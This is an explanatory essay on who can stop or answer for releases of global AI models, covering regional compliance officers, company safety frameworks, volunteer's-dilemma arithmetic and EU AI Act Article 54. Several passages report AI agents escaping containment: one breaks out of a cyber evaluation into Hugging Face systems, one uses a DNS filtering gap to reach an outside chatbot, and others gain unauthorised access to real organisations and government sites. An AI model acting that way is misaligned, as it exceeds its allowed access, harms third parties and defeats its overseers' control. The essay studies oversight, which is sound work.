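# Regional Compliance Officers and Accountability for Global AI Models

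## One model, several compliance offices: the question and its terms

A global AI model is one trained model that a company offers in many countries, usually with the same weights and core safeguards. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's responses. The laws on such a model differ by country or bloc, and authorities generally want somebody in their jurisdiction who can answer questions and receive orders. AI companies therefore hire compliance staff, name legal representatives and set up subsidiaries in the regions where they do business. The central executives and teams who train the model and decide on its release, here called the headquarters, usually work in one place.

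It is unclear whether a release under this arrangement has a decision owner, meaning an identifiable person or body with authority to approve it and a duty to answer for it afterwards. A regional officer may be the first to hear from a regulator about a problem with a model, yet have no say over whether it stays on the market. Staff at headquarters make that decision, but they may be reassured that several regional offices looked at the release and none protested. On the other hand, having several offices gives the company more chances to catch a mistake. Simple arithmetic helps show when each of these arguments holds, but some terms need defining first.

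### How a model reaches its users

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published enough about its process to serve as an example. Some of the safety work now starts during training, the first stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

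The company then evaluates the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes tests that estimate whether a model has reached a new tier of risk, such as being able to give people with only basic training real help in making a known biological weapon. Outside evaluators and red-teamers, who try to make the model misbehave, can add evidence. Approval depends on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If that risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If it is acceptable, staff write down why, including when their reasons would no longer hold. The company may release the model internally before releasing it to the public, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats the two releases as separate stages. After release, automated classifiers and human reviewers watch for problems, which employees,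 users, regulators or the press may also report.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The central judgement about risk therefore concerns the model, so the company doesn't need to repeat it for each market. But the legal duties are divided by region. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in the EU and OpenAI OpCo LLC in California.

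A company can easily vary what surrounds a model's weights from one country to the next. It can launch later in one place or not at all, switch off a feature, filter some answers or add a notice. OpenAI has limited how far it will adapt ChatGPT to different countries. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), its statement on the subject, says that language and tone may change but the substance and balance of facts may not. Where the law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer has to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. A ban on enabling severe harms, such as weapons of mass destruction, applies everywhere. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how it intends its models to behave, lets local adaptation override the stronger rules for consumer products only where legal compliance is at stake.

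The weights are harder to vary. Each training run produces one set, so a company that wants different weights for one country has to build a second model or fine-tune the first, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This does happen to a limited extent. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would suit the local dialect, culture and laws. But a fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights and probably keeps most of its abilities, including any dangerous ones that headquarters missed.

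A local filter may well solve some of a regional officer's problems, such as a chatbot giving answers that break a local law. But OpenAI's framework covers much larger risks, including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. If a model can help somebody make a pathogen, filtering its answers in Germany does little to protect Germans while people in neighbouring countries can still get those answers.

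### Regional officers and what they can stop

"Regional officer" here means any person or office responsible for compliance in one country or bloc, but the jobs differ. An authorised representative is a person or firm in the EU with a written mandate to act for a provider based outside it. "Provider" is the EU AI Act's term for the company that develops a model and places it on the market. A data protection officer advises a company on privacy law and monitors whether it complies. A local subsidiary is a separate company with its own directors, and may have legal duties to the authorities in its region. A regional head of legal affairs or compliance is an employee who explains local rules to headquarters and has whatever authority headquarters gives them.

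None of these titles determines what its holder can stop. *Worldwide halt* is the power to end a model's training, release or operation everywhere. *Regional withholding* is the power to keep a model or feature out of one region while it stays available elsewhere. A *right to object* lets an officer take a concern to more senior people, who may do nothing.

The weaker powers sometimes have the same effect as the strongest. Keeping a model out of a market as large as the EU costs money, so a company may decide to repair the flaw for everyone. An objection can also lead to such a repair if it reaches a regulator. But in both cases headquarters still decides whether the repair is worth it.

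### Accountability and many hands

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not be formal or follow in every case, but unless they are possible, the actor is merely supplying information. This definition can be checked, and it is narrower than common usage, which applies the word to almost anything good about an institution, from openness to courteous service.

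Transparency falls short of accountability, because publishing a safety policy lets anyone read it but does not entitle anyone to demand an explanation. Control is broader than accountability. Bovens counted accountability as one form of control, since people can also direct conduct in advance through orders, money or law. The power to stop a model and the duty to answer for it can therefore end up with different people, which is what critics of regional compliance have most reason to fear. An officer may have to explain to a regulator a release that she could not have prevented, while no regulator can question the executive who could have stopped it.

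Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Bovens listed four ways for a forum to respond. It can hold the organisation itself to account and leave aside who did what inside it. It can make the person at the top answer for everyone below. It can blame any one member for the whole, which he thought appropriate only in special circumstances, such as a small cabinet. Or it can judge each person by his or her own contribution. Bovens thought the last option much the best morally, but it requires somebody to reconstruct the contributions, which is hard when they come from offices in several countries. A company with a global model has both the problem of many hands and the reverse problem, which Bovens called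 "many eyes", in which one organisation answers to several forums that apply different criteria.

A regional officer can also offer the excuse that headquarters would have released the model anyway, which may be true. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, objected that if "someone else would have done it" excuses one person, it excuses each of the others in turn, and then nobody is responsible. He advised describing the failure more narrowly. An officer may bear little responsibility for a worldwide release but a great deal for failing to pass on a regulator's warning.

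For the future, Thompson wanted organisations to appoint overseers with a duty to watch for structural faults and correct them or recommend corrections. Overseers need both independence and knowledge, and he admitted that the two conflict, because inside knowledge tends to come from friends inside the organisation. Regional officers feel this conflict acutely, since distance from headquarters may make them more independent but is unlikely to make them better informed. Thompson noticed the irony that his remedy adds still more hands, but he accepted it because the new hands would have precisely defined responsibilities. On his view, a company with eight compliance offices does not have too many, provided each has a clear job.

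### Three lines of defence

Many companies divide this work using a scheme they call the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI developer might use it. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and manage the resulting risks. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who help, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of both and reports to the board of directors. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that the scheme is meant to prevent gaps and duplicated work when several teams share risk management.

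A regional compliance officer would normally belong to the second line, but the first line, the people training the model, may be nine time zones away. This makes one of the criticisms Schuett collected especially relevant: second-line staff may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Another criticism is that the scheme creates a false sense of security or, as two scholars he quoted put it, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

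The scheme is nevertheless popular. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew it reported that their organisation followed it. There is little other evidence in its favour, since Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk. He concluded that much depends on how a company sets them up, but not that they fail.

### Why more officers might mean fewer objections

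The worry about having several people in charge can be stated precisely as a game. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game in which one volunteer is enough to secure something everyone in a group wants, but each member would rather someone else volunteered.

Suppose that *n* officers all know that a release will do harm, and that one objection is enough to prevent it. Objecting costs an officer *c*, in time, goodwill or perhaps a promotion. Preventing the harm is worth *b* to each of them, and *b* is larger than *c*. An officer who objects ends up with *b* − *c* for certain. One who keeps quiet gets the full *b* if anyone else objects, and nothing if all the others keep quiet too. Let *q* be the probability that any one officer keeps quiet. In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone follows the same strategy and nobody gains by changing it, the two choices must be worth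 the same:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The probability that all *n* keep quiet is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). A sole officer always objects, having nobody else to wait for. The results below assume that the burden of objecting is a fifth of the value of prevention, so c/b = 0.2.

| Officers who could object | Chance that a given officer objects | Chance that nobody objects |
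|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 4 | 42% | 12% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

The game also has equilibria in which exactly one officer objects and the rest rely on that officer. These are better for the group, but Diekmann (1993) pointed out in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* that players usually cannot reach them without coordination. A rule that names one person as responsible is a way to coordinate, which is the best theoretical reason for wanting a decision owner.

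The right-hand column is a poor forecast, though. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) reviews experiments in which larger groups were more likely to produce a volunteer, contrary to the theory. In a 1968 study, people heard what they took to be an epileptic fit, and the probability that at least one person in a group of five would help was 0.99. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found in the laboratory that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that cases with no volunteer were rarer. The sole officer who always objects is also an idealisation. In a whistleblowing experiment by Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), only about 60% of insiders reported when the outcome depended on them.

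The effect on individuals still holds, and it may be strongest where it does the most damage. In 1993 Diekmann reported an experiment with students in Mannheim in which volunteering cost one player 40 and everyone else 50. When the player with the lower cost had one partner, 33% left the job to the partner. With four others in the group, 70% left it to someone else. In the most unequal pairs, with costs of 20 and 80, the player with the higher cost left it to the other 93% of the time. These were single choices on a questionnaire for a few marks, and the pattern was less clear in groups of five than in pairs. Still, it is easy to imagine regional officers assuming that a safety team at headquarters can object more easily than they can, while the safety team treats the regional offices as an extra safeguard.

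Evidence from closer to office life supports the same conclusion, with qualifications. *Reporting Fraud* describes an experiment in which managers with strong evidence of fraud were more likely to report it if they alone knew, apparently because they felt more personally responsible. The difference disappeared when the evidence was weak. An earlier version of the study by Choo and colleagues, *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility*, found that people did not leave reporting to others when they expected to gain money by reporting. Diffusion of responsibility therefore seems to depend on the incentives that a company or legislature sets.

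### Why more officers might catch more

The opposite case starts from the fact that officers often do not know a flaw exists. Suppose four offices each examine a release, each has a 30% chance of detecting a given flaw, and any one of them can stop the release. The chance that all four miss the flaw is 0.7^4, or 24%, so they stop the flawed release 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a single office.

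False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each office also objects wrongly to 5% of sound releases, the four together block about 19% of them (1 − 0.95^4). A company losing that many sound releases would soon look for a way to take the veto back. Requiring two objections instead of one would reduce the share of sound releases blocked to about 1%, but it would also reduce the share of unsound releases blocked to 35%. Regional withholding makes wrongful objections less harmful, because only one region loses the release when an officer is mistaken.

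All of these numbers are illustrative, and they depend heavily on three assumptions. The first is that the offices detect flaws independently. If all four rely on the same evaluation from headquarters and miss the same flaws, the 76% falls to 30%. The second is that they have equal information. An office that gets a summary two days before launch will detect less than 30% of flaws. The third is that the officers have the power to stop a release. If they can only object, and headquarters acts on each objection half the time, the four of them stop a flawed release 48% of the time.

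The two arguments conflict less than they appear to. Suppose an officer has found a flaw and knows that each of three colleagues has a 30% chance of having found it too. Even if every colleague who noticed would speak up, the chance that at least one will is only 66%. Silence is worth at most 0.66*b*, while objecting is worth 0.8*b* under the same assumptions as before, so the officer objects, as does anyone else who noticed. Free-riding returns only when colleagues are likely to have found the same flaw. With four offices, that happens once each has a better than 42% chance of detecting it. Above that threshold, the chance of a stop stays at 88% however good detection becomes.

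Splitting compliance among regions should therefore help most where each office has different information and can act on it, as is plausibly the case with complaints in local languages and questions from local regulators. It should help least with a model's core abilities, because every office is probably reading the same report from headquarters and may well assume that someone more senior has read it carefully.

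Which of these situations a company is in depends on facts that an organisation chart rarely shows. Four questions bring them out when a release has gone wrong, or nearly has:

1. **Who knew of the problem?** This covers what headquarters knew, what the regional officers knew, and whether either told the other in time.
2. **Who could stop the model?** A person who could only object does not count, however senior.
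3. **How far did the stop reach?** It may have covered one feature in one country, a whole region, or the world.
4. **Who answered afterwards?** Somebody has to have explained the decision to a forum that could ask questions and impose consequences, and it matters whether that was the person who made it.

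## What AI companies disclose about who can stop a release

The question of who could stop the model is the only one of the four that a company can answer before anything goes wrong. The obvious place to answer it is the company's safety framework, a published policy for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding how to respond. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) all have one.

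The published material covers who advises and who approves better than who could reverse an approval at short notice. OpenAI gives a formal role to a regional body, the board of its Irish subsidiary, but does not specify whether that board can stop a release. "Not disclosed" marks such gaps. Someone may still hold the power under an internal rule that the company keeps private.

### What California and New York make companies publish

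California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and the internal governance that ensures staff follow the process. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

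A company can satisfy California's requirement to describe its governance without naming anyone. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement, and the part on responsibility fills one short page. Its main assurance is nearly circular: OpenAI's American and Irish companies maintain governance structures designed to meet the applicable laws. For detail on how it governs deployment, OpenAI refers the reader to an appendix of an older policy, its Preparedness Framework.

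Fortune (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, not a legal requirement. OpenAI (2026), announcing the newer document, called the framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The rules on who approves a release are therefore in the voluntary document, and it is unclear whether the cross-reference in the legal one makes them enforceable. SB 53 may even encourage this arrangement, because a developer must comply with whatever it publishes, and a precise rule about who signs off would be easier to violate than a vague one.

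### OpenAI's approval chain

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, has a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommend safeguards for risky releases. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The appendix defines "leadership" as the chief executive or somebody the chief executive designates, and it lets the board reverse a decision. These rules identify a decision owner by title, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether Sam Altman, the chief executive, approved a given release himself or had designated somebody else.

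The word "oversees" does not specify whether the committee can block a release. Fortune (2025) reported that the four-member committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has the authority to halt a release it finds unsafe. Kolter said that its remit extended well beyond existential risks, and the article's examples included a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, so a halt could presumably apply worldwide.

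OpenAI Ireland Limited, based in Dublin, is the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, and its directors exercise "systemic risk oversight under this Framework for EU purposes". OpenAI doesn't explain the phrase, which might mean that the directors can refuse to put a model on the EU market, or only that they receive briefings. A company's directors can normally decide what it sells, but its parent can normally replace them, so even a clear legal power might not let the directors block a release if the parent company in San Francisco seriously disagreed.

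The Irish board has little visible part in writing the rules it oversees. OpenAI lists who may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. None of these is a regional post. The legal department runs the process and presents material changes to both the Irish board and Kolter's committee "for oversight". OpenAI does not disclose whether either body can reject a change.

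OpenAI has also proposed stronger vetoes, though over training rather than releases. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's guidelines for safety cases, a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist should review the safety argument for a training run, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety argument and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this. OpenAI said it had started applying the guidelines.

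An individual veto is stronger than a right to object because its holder can stop a release without persuading anyone else. But all three veto holders would read the same safety case and might well miss the same flaws. A regional officer with different information might add more than a fourth senior scientist would, but the report mentions no regional veto.

### The stops that OpenAI used in 2026

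OpenAI's experience in 2026 is unusually useful because the company halted some of its own work. In July, its models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's immediate response was to stop running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It later imposed longer pauses and then delayed a release.

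| Stop | What it covered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet | OpenAI restored a limited path fairly quickly and reviewed other work case by case |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold afterwards |
| September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and running them with tools | 20 September to 1 October |
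| Announced 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given at the time |

The August announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), lists the company as its author and does not name the person who ordered the pause. It attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to OpenAI's conclusion on 7 August that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in the Preparedness Framework. As Fortune reported in July, the policy for that level was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

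OpenAI's pause was narrower than a complete halt. Smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead, as did the Astra work that met the company's new security requirements, while a significant number of Astra jobs stayed paused. This may well have been consistent with the policy, if the new controls were good enough for a Critical model. But OpenAI itself judged whether they were, and it was changing the policy at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

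The September pause began with a smaller escape. An agent working on a search task in a closed training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned to start a fresh run.

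The public learned of OpenAI's training pause several days after the escape. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing other incidents involving federal websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Condon does not name anyone who ordered the pause.

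OpenAI has since made it faster to stop a research job. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes a central "Control Room" that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if researchers haven't built a stop into their own programs. This fixes the mechanical problem that the September escape exposed, although somebody still has to give the order.

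Only the last stop in the table concerned a release. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision, and Jain's public explanation does not show that she did.

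The delay is still good evidence that staff objections can stop a launch at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that they would do so in an ordinary month, because the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, days after a training pause, and while Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown. The objections also came from OpenAI's researchers, so the delay does not show how the company would respond to a concern from a regional office.

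### Anthropic: an officer, a trust and the founders

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023) and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May 2026. The policy's central post is the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who makes sure the company carries it out. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took the post in October 2024. Under the versions in force from then until February 2026, he and the chief executive together made the final decision to deploy a model that might need stronger safeguards, and they had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Version 3.0, a full rewrite of the policy in February 2026, may have changed this division of authority.

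The arrangement came closer than most to identifying a decision owner, since it named a specific person alongside the chief executive. Kaplan was also Anthropic's chief science officer, so he had plenty of the inside knowledge that Thompson wanted in an overseer but less of the independence.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to provide the independence. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company's 2023 design lets them choose a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy expanded the trust's role. The trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and gives the trust regular briefings.

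These powers help the trustees find out about a problem. In its notes on the 2026 versions, Anthropic mentions no power for them to stop a release. The trust could presumably stop one by choosing directors who then pressure the chief executive, but that would take months, too slow for a launch that takes days.

Anthropic's S-1, the October 2026 filing for its planned stock-market listing, also discloses that the founders hold 50.1% of the votes. If they agree with each other, they can win any ordinary shareholder vote. Shareholders rarely vote on product releases, though, so this too is mostly an indirect power. It probably matters most if the founders and the trust's directors have a lasting disagreement about how cautious the company should be.

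Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps its legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary policy. The voluntary policy had four versions between late February and late May 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require one. This doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, and it leaves the decision to whoever runs the company at the time.

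The version history records no pause under the policy, and the halt to two Anthropic models in June 2026 came from the US government. In August, according to Axios, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. These cases were fewer and less elaborate than OpenAI's, but the failures were similar.

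A regional officer at Anthropic would have at least one documented route for raising a concern. In March 2026 the company published an update to its policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting the people who report them. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This amounts to a right to object. The version history does not disclose whether any regional officer has a part in approving releases.

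### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four companies' 2025 frameworks mostly assign authority to committees or job titles. Google DeepMind had internal councils approve the response when a model reached a warning threshold. Microsoft left the final decision on deployment to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. Meta's framework focused on what the company would do. It would not release a model that it judged high-risk, and it would stop developing one that it judged critical. xAI planned to assign a "risk owner" to each main area of risk, but that person could be responsible for reducing a risk without being able to hold up a release.

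Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them or hide their reasoning from human auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the shutdown rule is right for a machine but doesn't settle which person has the power to shut it down.

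The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded seven companies in its AI Safety Index of July 2025. It did not grade Microsoft. Anthropic got the highest mark, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C, Google DeepMind with a C−, and xAI and Meta with a D each. The grades covered far more than release authority and predate SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework and every pause in 2026, so they are weak evidence of who could stop a model now.

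### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to replace this variety with a standard that an outsider can check. They ask who inside an organisation can stop a system and who answers for approving it. A satisfactory answer has four parts:

- The name of an identifiable person with defined authority. A committee, function or title won't do.
- The date on which the arrangement came into force or will do so.
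- A number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions staff challenged and how many changed as a result.
- A stop that people have used, or tested under independent observation, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

The paper proposes publishing a company's response as a non-answer if any part is missing. It favors an admission that the company has not yet stopped anything over a description of a process. It also warns against treating the number of stops as a score, since many stops may mean either vigilant supervision or poor control earlier in the process. It places the most value on the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anybody needed a stop.

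Applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, the standard gives mixed results.

| Part of the standard | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | Jared Kaplan as Responsible Scaling Officer from October 2024, deciding jointly with the chief executive until the rewrite of February 2026 | The chief executive or an unnamed designee. Who delayed GPT-6.1 Astra is not disclosed |
| Date | Anthropic dates every version, most recently 3.3 on 26 May 2026 | OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 |
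| Number | The version history gives no count of decisions challenged or changed | The Frontier Governance Framework gives no such count |
| Stop used or tested | The version history records no pause | Two training pauses and one delayed release, plus an automatic stop that failed on 20 September |

OpenAI does better on stops largely because it had more to stop. A company with no incidents would have an empty cell in the last row and might still be safer. But the row is useful because it can reveal failures that a description of governance would miss. Before September, OpenAI could have sincerely described its automatic shutdown, and only the escape showed that it didn't work.

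The third row is the emptiest, and companies could fill it with little effort. They can publish unflattering information about themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Publishing a count of challenged releases would be no more embarrassing, and would let readers see whether objections change anything.

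The most contentious part is the requirement to name one person for each release. If a release goes wrong, the company could dismiss that person and leave in place the deadlines, incentives and inadequate testing that caused the failure. Bovens had a similar worry about blaming one member for the conduct of a whole organization.

Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that naming a person keeps committees from obscuring who made a decision, and that one person should not take the blame for a whole institution's failure. The name would come with a record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, whether anyone could still have stopped it and what happened afterwards. The record should also include earlier decisions that made the release hard to avoid, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Any later review would judge how the person decided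 rather than the outcome, so a reasonable decision with a bad result would be defensible. They concede that too much personal exposure makes people choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients, and that a complex failure won't always trace back to one person.

This is a good reply to a company that keeps the full record, but it works less well for the proposed first step. The public would see only a summary, with the owner's name and whether anyone challenged the decision, while the evidence and the challengers' names would go to an independent supervisor inside the company. No such supervisor exists yet, and creating one would take a contract. Until then, outsiders would get the name without most of the context that is supposed to make naming fair. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this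 kind of decision review, so they have an interest in companies keeping such records.

Even so, the first proposed step would help regional officers. Each laboratory would publish a "governance map" listing who holds each power to stop a system, who can override that person, and to whom the company must report an override. OpenAI's map would have to show whether the Irish board can withhold a model.

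### A flaw found in Dublin

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the missing details. Suppose OpenAI plans to launch a new model worldwide on a Thursday. On Tuesday, a compliance officer at OpenAI Ireland learns that the model's safeguards against helping to make biological weapons fail when the user writes in Polish. She has checked the finding, and it is correct. Her objection might go through the following steps.

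1. She reports the flaw. OpenAI's incident plan has procedures for judging how severe a reported problem is and for notifying "appropriate internal teams". Not disclosed: which teams these are, how quickly they must act, and whether a flaw in an unreleased model counts as an incident.
2. The Safety Advisory Group considers it and makes a recommendation. Not disclosed: whether a regional officer can put a matter before the group, and whether the launch has to wait for its advice.
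3. Leadership decides. The officer can argue that the remaining risk is no longer acceptable, or that the written reasons for accepting it no longer hold. Not disclosed: whether the approval lapses while somebody checks.
4. The directors of OpenAI Ireland discuss it, as part of their oversight for EU purposes. Not disclosed: whether they can keep the model out of the EU, and whether they could meet before Thursday.
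5. The Safety and Security Committee hears of it and can halt the release. Not disclosed: how a matter gets from Dublin to the committee, and whether the Irish board can refer one.

The officer might know the head of safety systems and get the launch postponed the same day with one message. The GPT-6.1 Astra delay suggests that OpenAI sometimes listens. But that outcome would depend on her contacts, and a new officer in a small office may have none.

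She has a good reason to speak up. A European office might find a flaw that appears only in Polish, while headquarters might miss it, so she can't assume that a colleague has already reported it. The volunteer's dilemma is weak here, and the main risk is that her report arrives too late.

If the Irish directors can withhold the model, and do, Europe gains some time but little safety, because anyone outside the EU can still prompt the model in Polish. The decision would keep OpenAI Ireland from placing a dangerous model on the EU market, but its main value would probably be as pressure on headquarters.

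Under the system OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The Frontier Governance Framework has no comparable rule for doubts about a launch. If nobody has resolved the officer's objection by the end of her two days, the published rules don't determine whether the launch goes ahead.

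California's SB 53 would not help her in time either. It requires large developers to let employees who work on these risks report serious dangers anonymously, but the company only has to share those reports with its officers and directors once a quarter. The law also probably does not protect somebody employed in Ireland.

A regional compliance officer's clearest right arises after a model has launched. According to 日本時事新聞, any OpenAI employee can propose that the company publicly disclose an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Disclosure could bring the incident before a forum that can hold the company to account.

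*Who Can Say No?* proposes a written path for taking concerns from a named senior person to the board and then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. Of the paper's proposals, this one would help the regional compliance officer most. In a case like this, the time limits would have to total less than two days, or the launch would have to wait until they had run out.

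## The EU AI Act: a representative in Europe, responsibility at the top

The EU AI Act requires most foreign AI companies to appoint somebody in Europe who can answer the regulator's questions and who must resign if the company breaks the law. The appointee has no say over releases. A code of practice under the Act covers releases, but it assigns responsibility by seniority, so a company could fill every post with people in California. Under the Act, only the European Commission clearly has the power to take a general-purpose model off the European market against the company's wishes. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, but so far it has mainly asked questions.

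### What Article 54 requires

Article 54 of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, sets out the representative's job in roughly this order.

1. A provider established outside the EU appoints an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Open-source models with public weights are exempt unless they present systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.
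2. The mandate must empower the representative to verify that the provider has drawn up the required technical documentation and met its other obligations. For the most advanced models, these include evaluating the model and reducing systemic risks.
3. The representative keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. It holds the copy for national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.
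4. When the AI Office makes a reasoned request, the representative supplies the information needed to demonstrate compliance. The authorities can address the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it.
5. If the representative considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is breaching its obligations, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why.

The representative verifies that the model meets EU rules, much as an auditor verifies accounts without deciding how the company spends its money. The Institute's short summary of the article overstates the job by making the representative responsible for ensuring that the model complies.

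Verification can still be demanding because it may require access to a wide range of internal documents, as Friedl notes for the law firm Taylor Wessing. The provider must enable the representative to carry out its tasks, so headquarters would break the law by withholding the documents needed for the check. Headquarters may have no such duty to an ordinary compliance employee in a regional office.

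The weak point is that Article 54 sets no deadline for the representative's check. A provider has to appoint its representative before launch, but it can launch before the check is done.

### What quitting achieves

When the mandate ends, the model stays on the provider's servers, and people in Europe can keep using it. Whether ending the mandate puts the provider in breach depends on the timing.

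A representative that quits before launch can briefly delay the model's release in the EU. Suppose that, in the earlier case of a flaw that appears only in Polish, the American company has no European subsidiary and uses a Dublin firm as its representative. The firm learns of the flaw on Tuesday, concludes that the company is neglecting its duty to reduce systemic risk, and quits on Wednesday. The company now has no representative, so it can't lawfully place the new model on the EU market on Thursday. But it can still launch everywhere else on schedule, and it can sign a mandate with another firm as soon as it finds one willing, since Article 54 imposes no waiting period.

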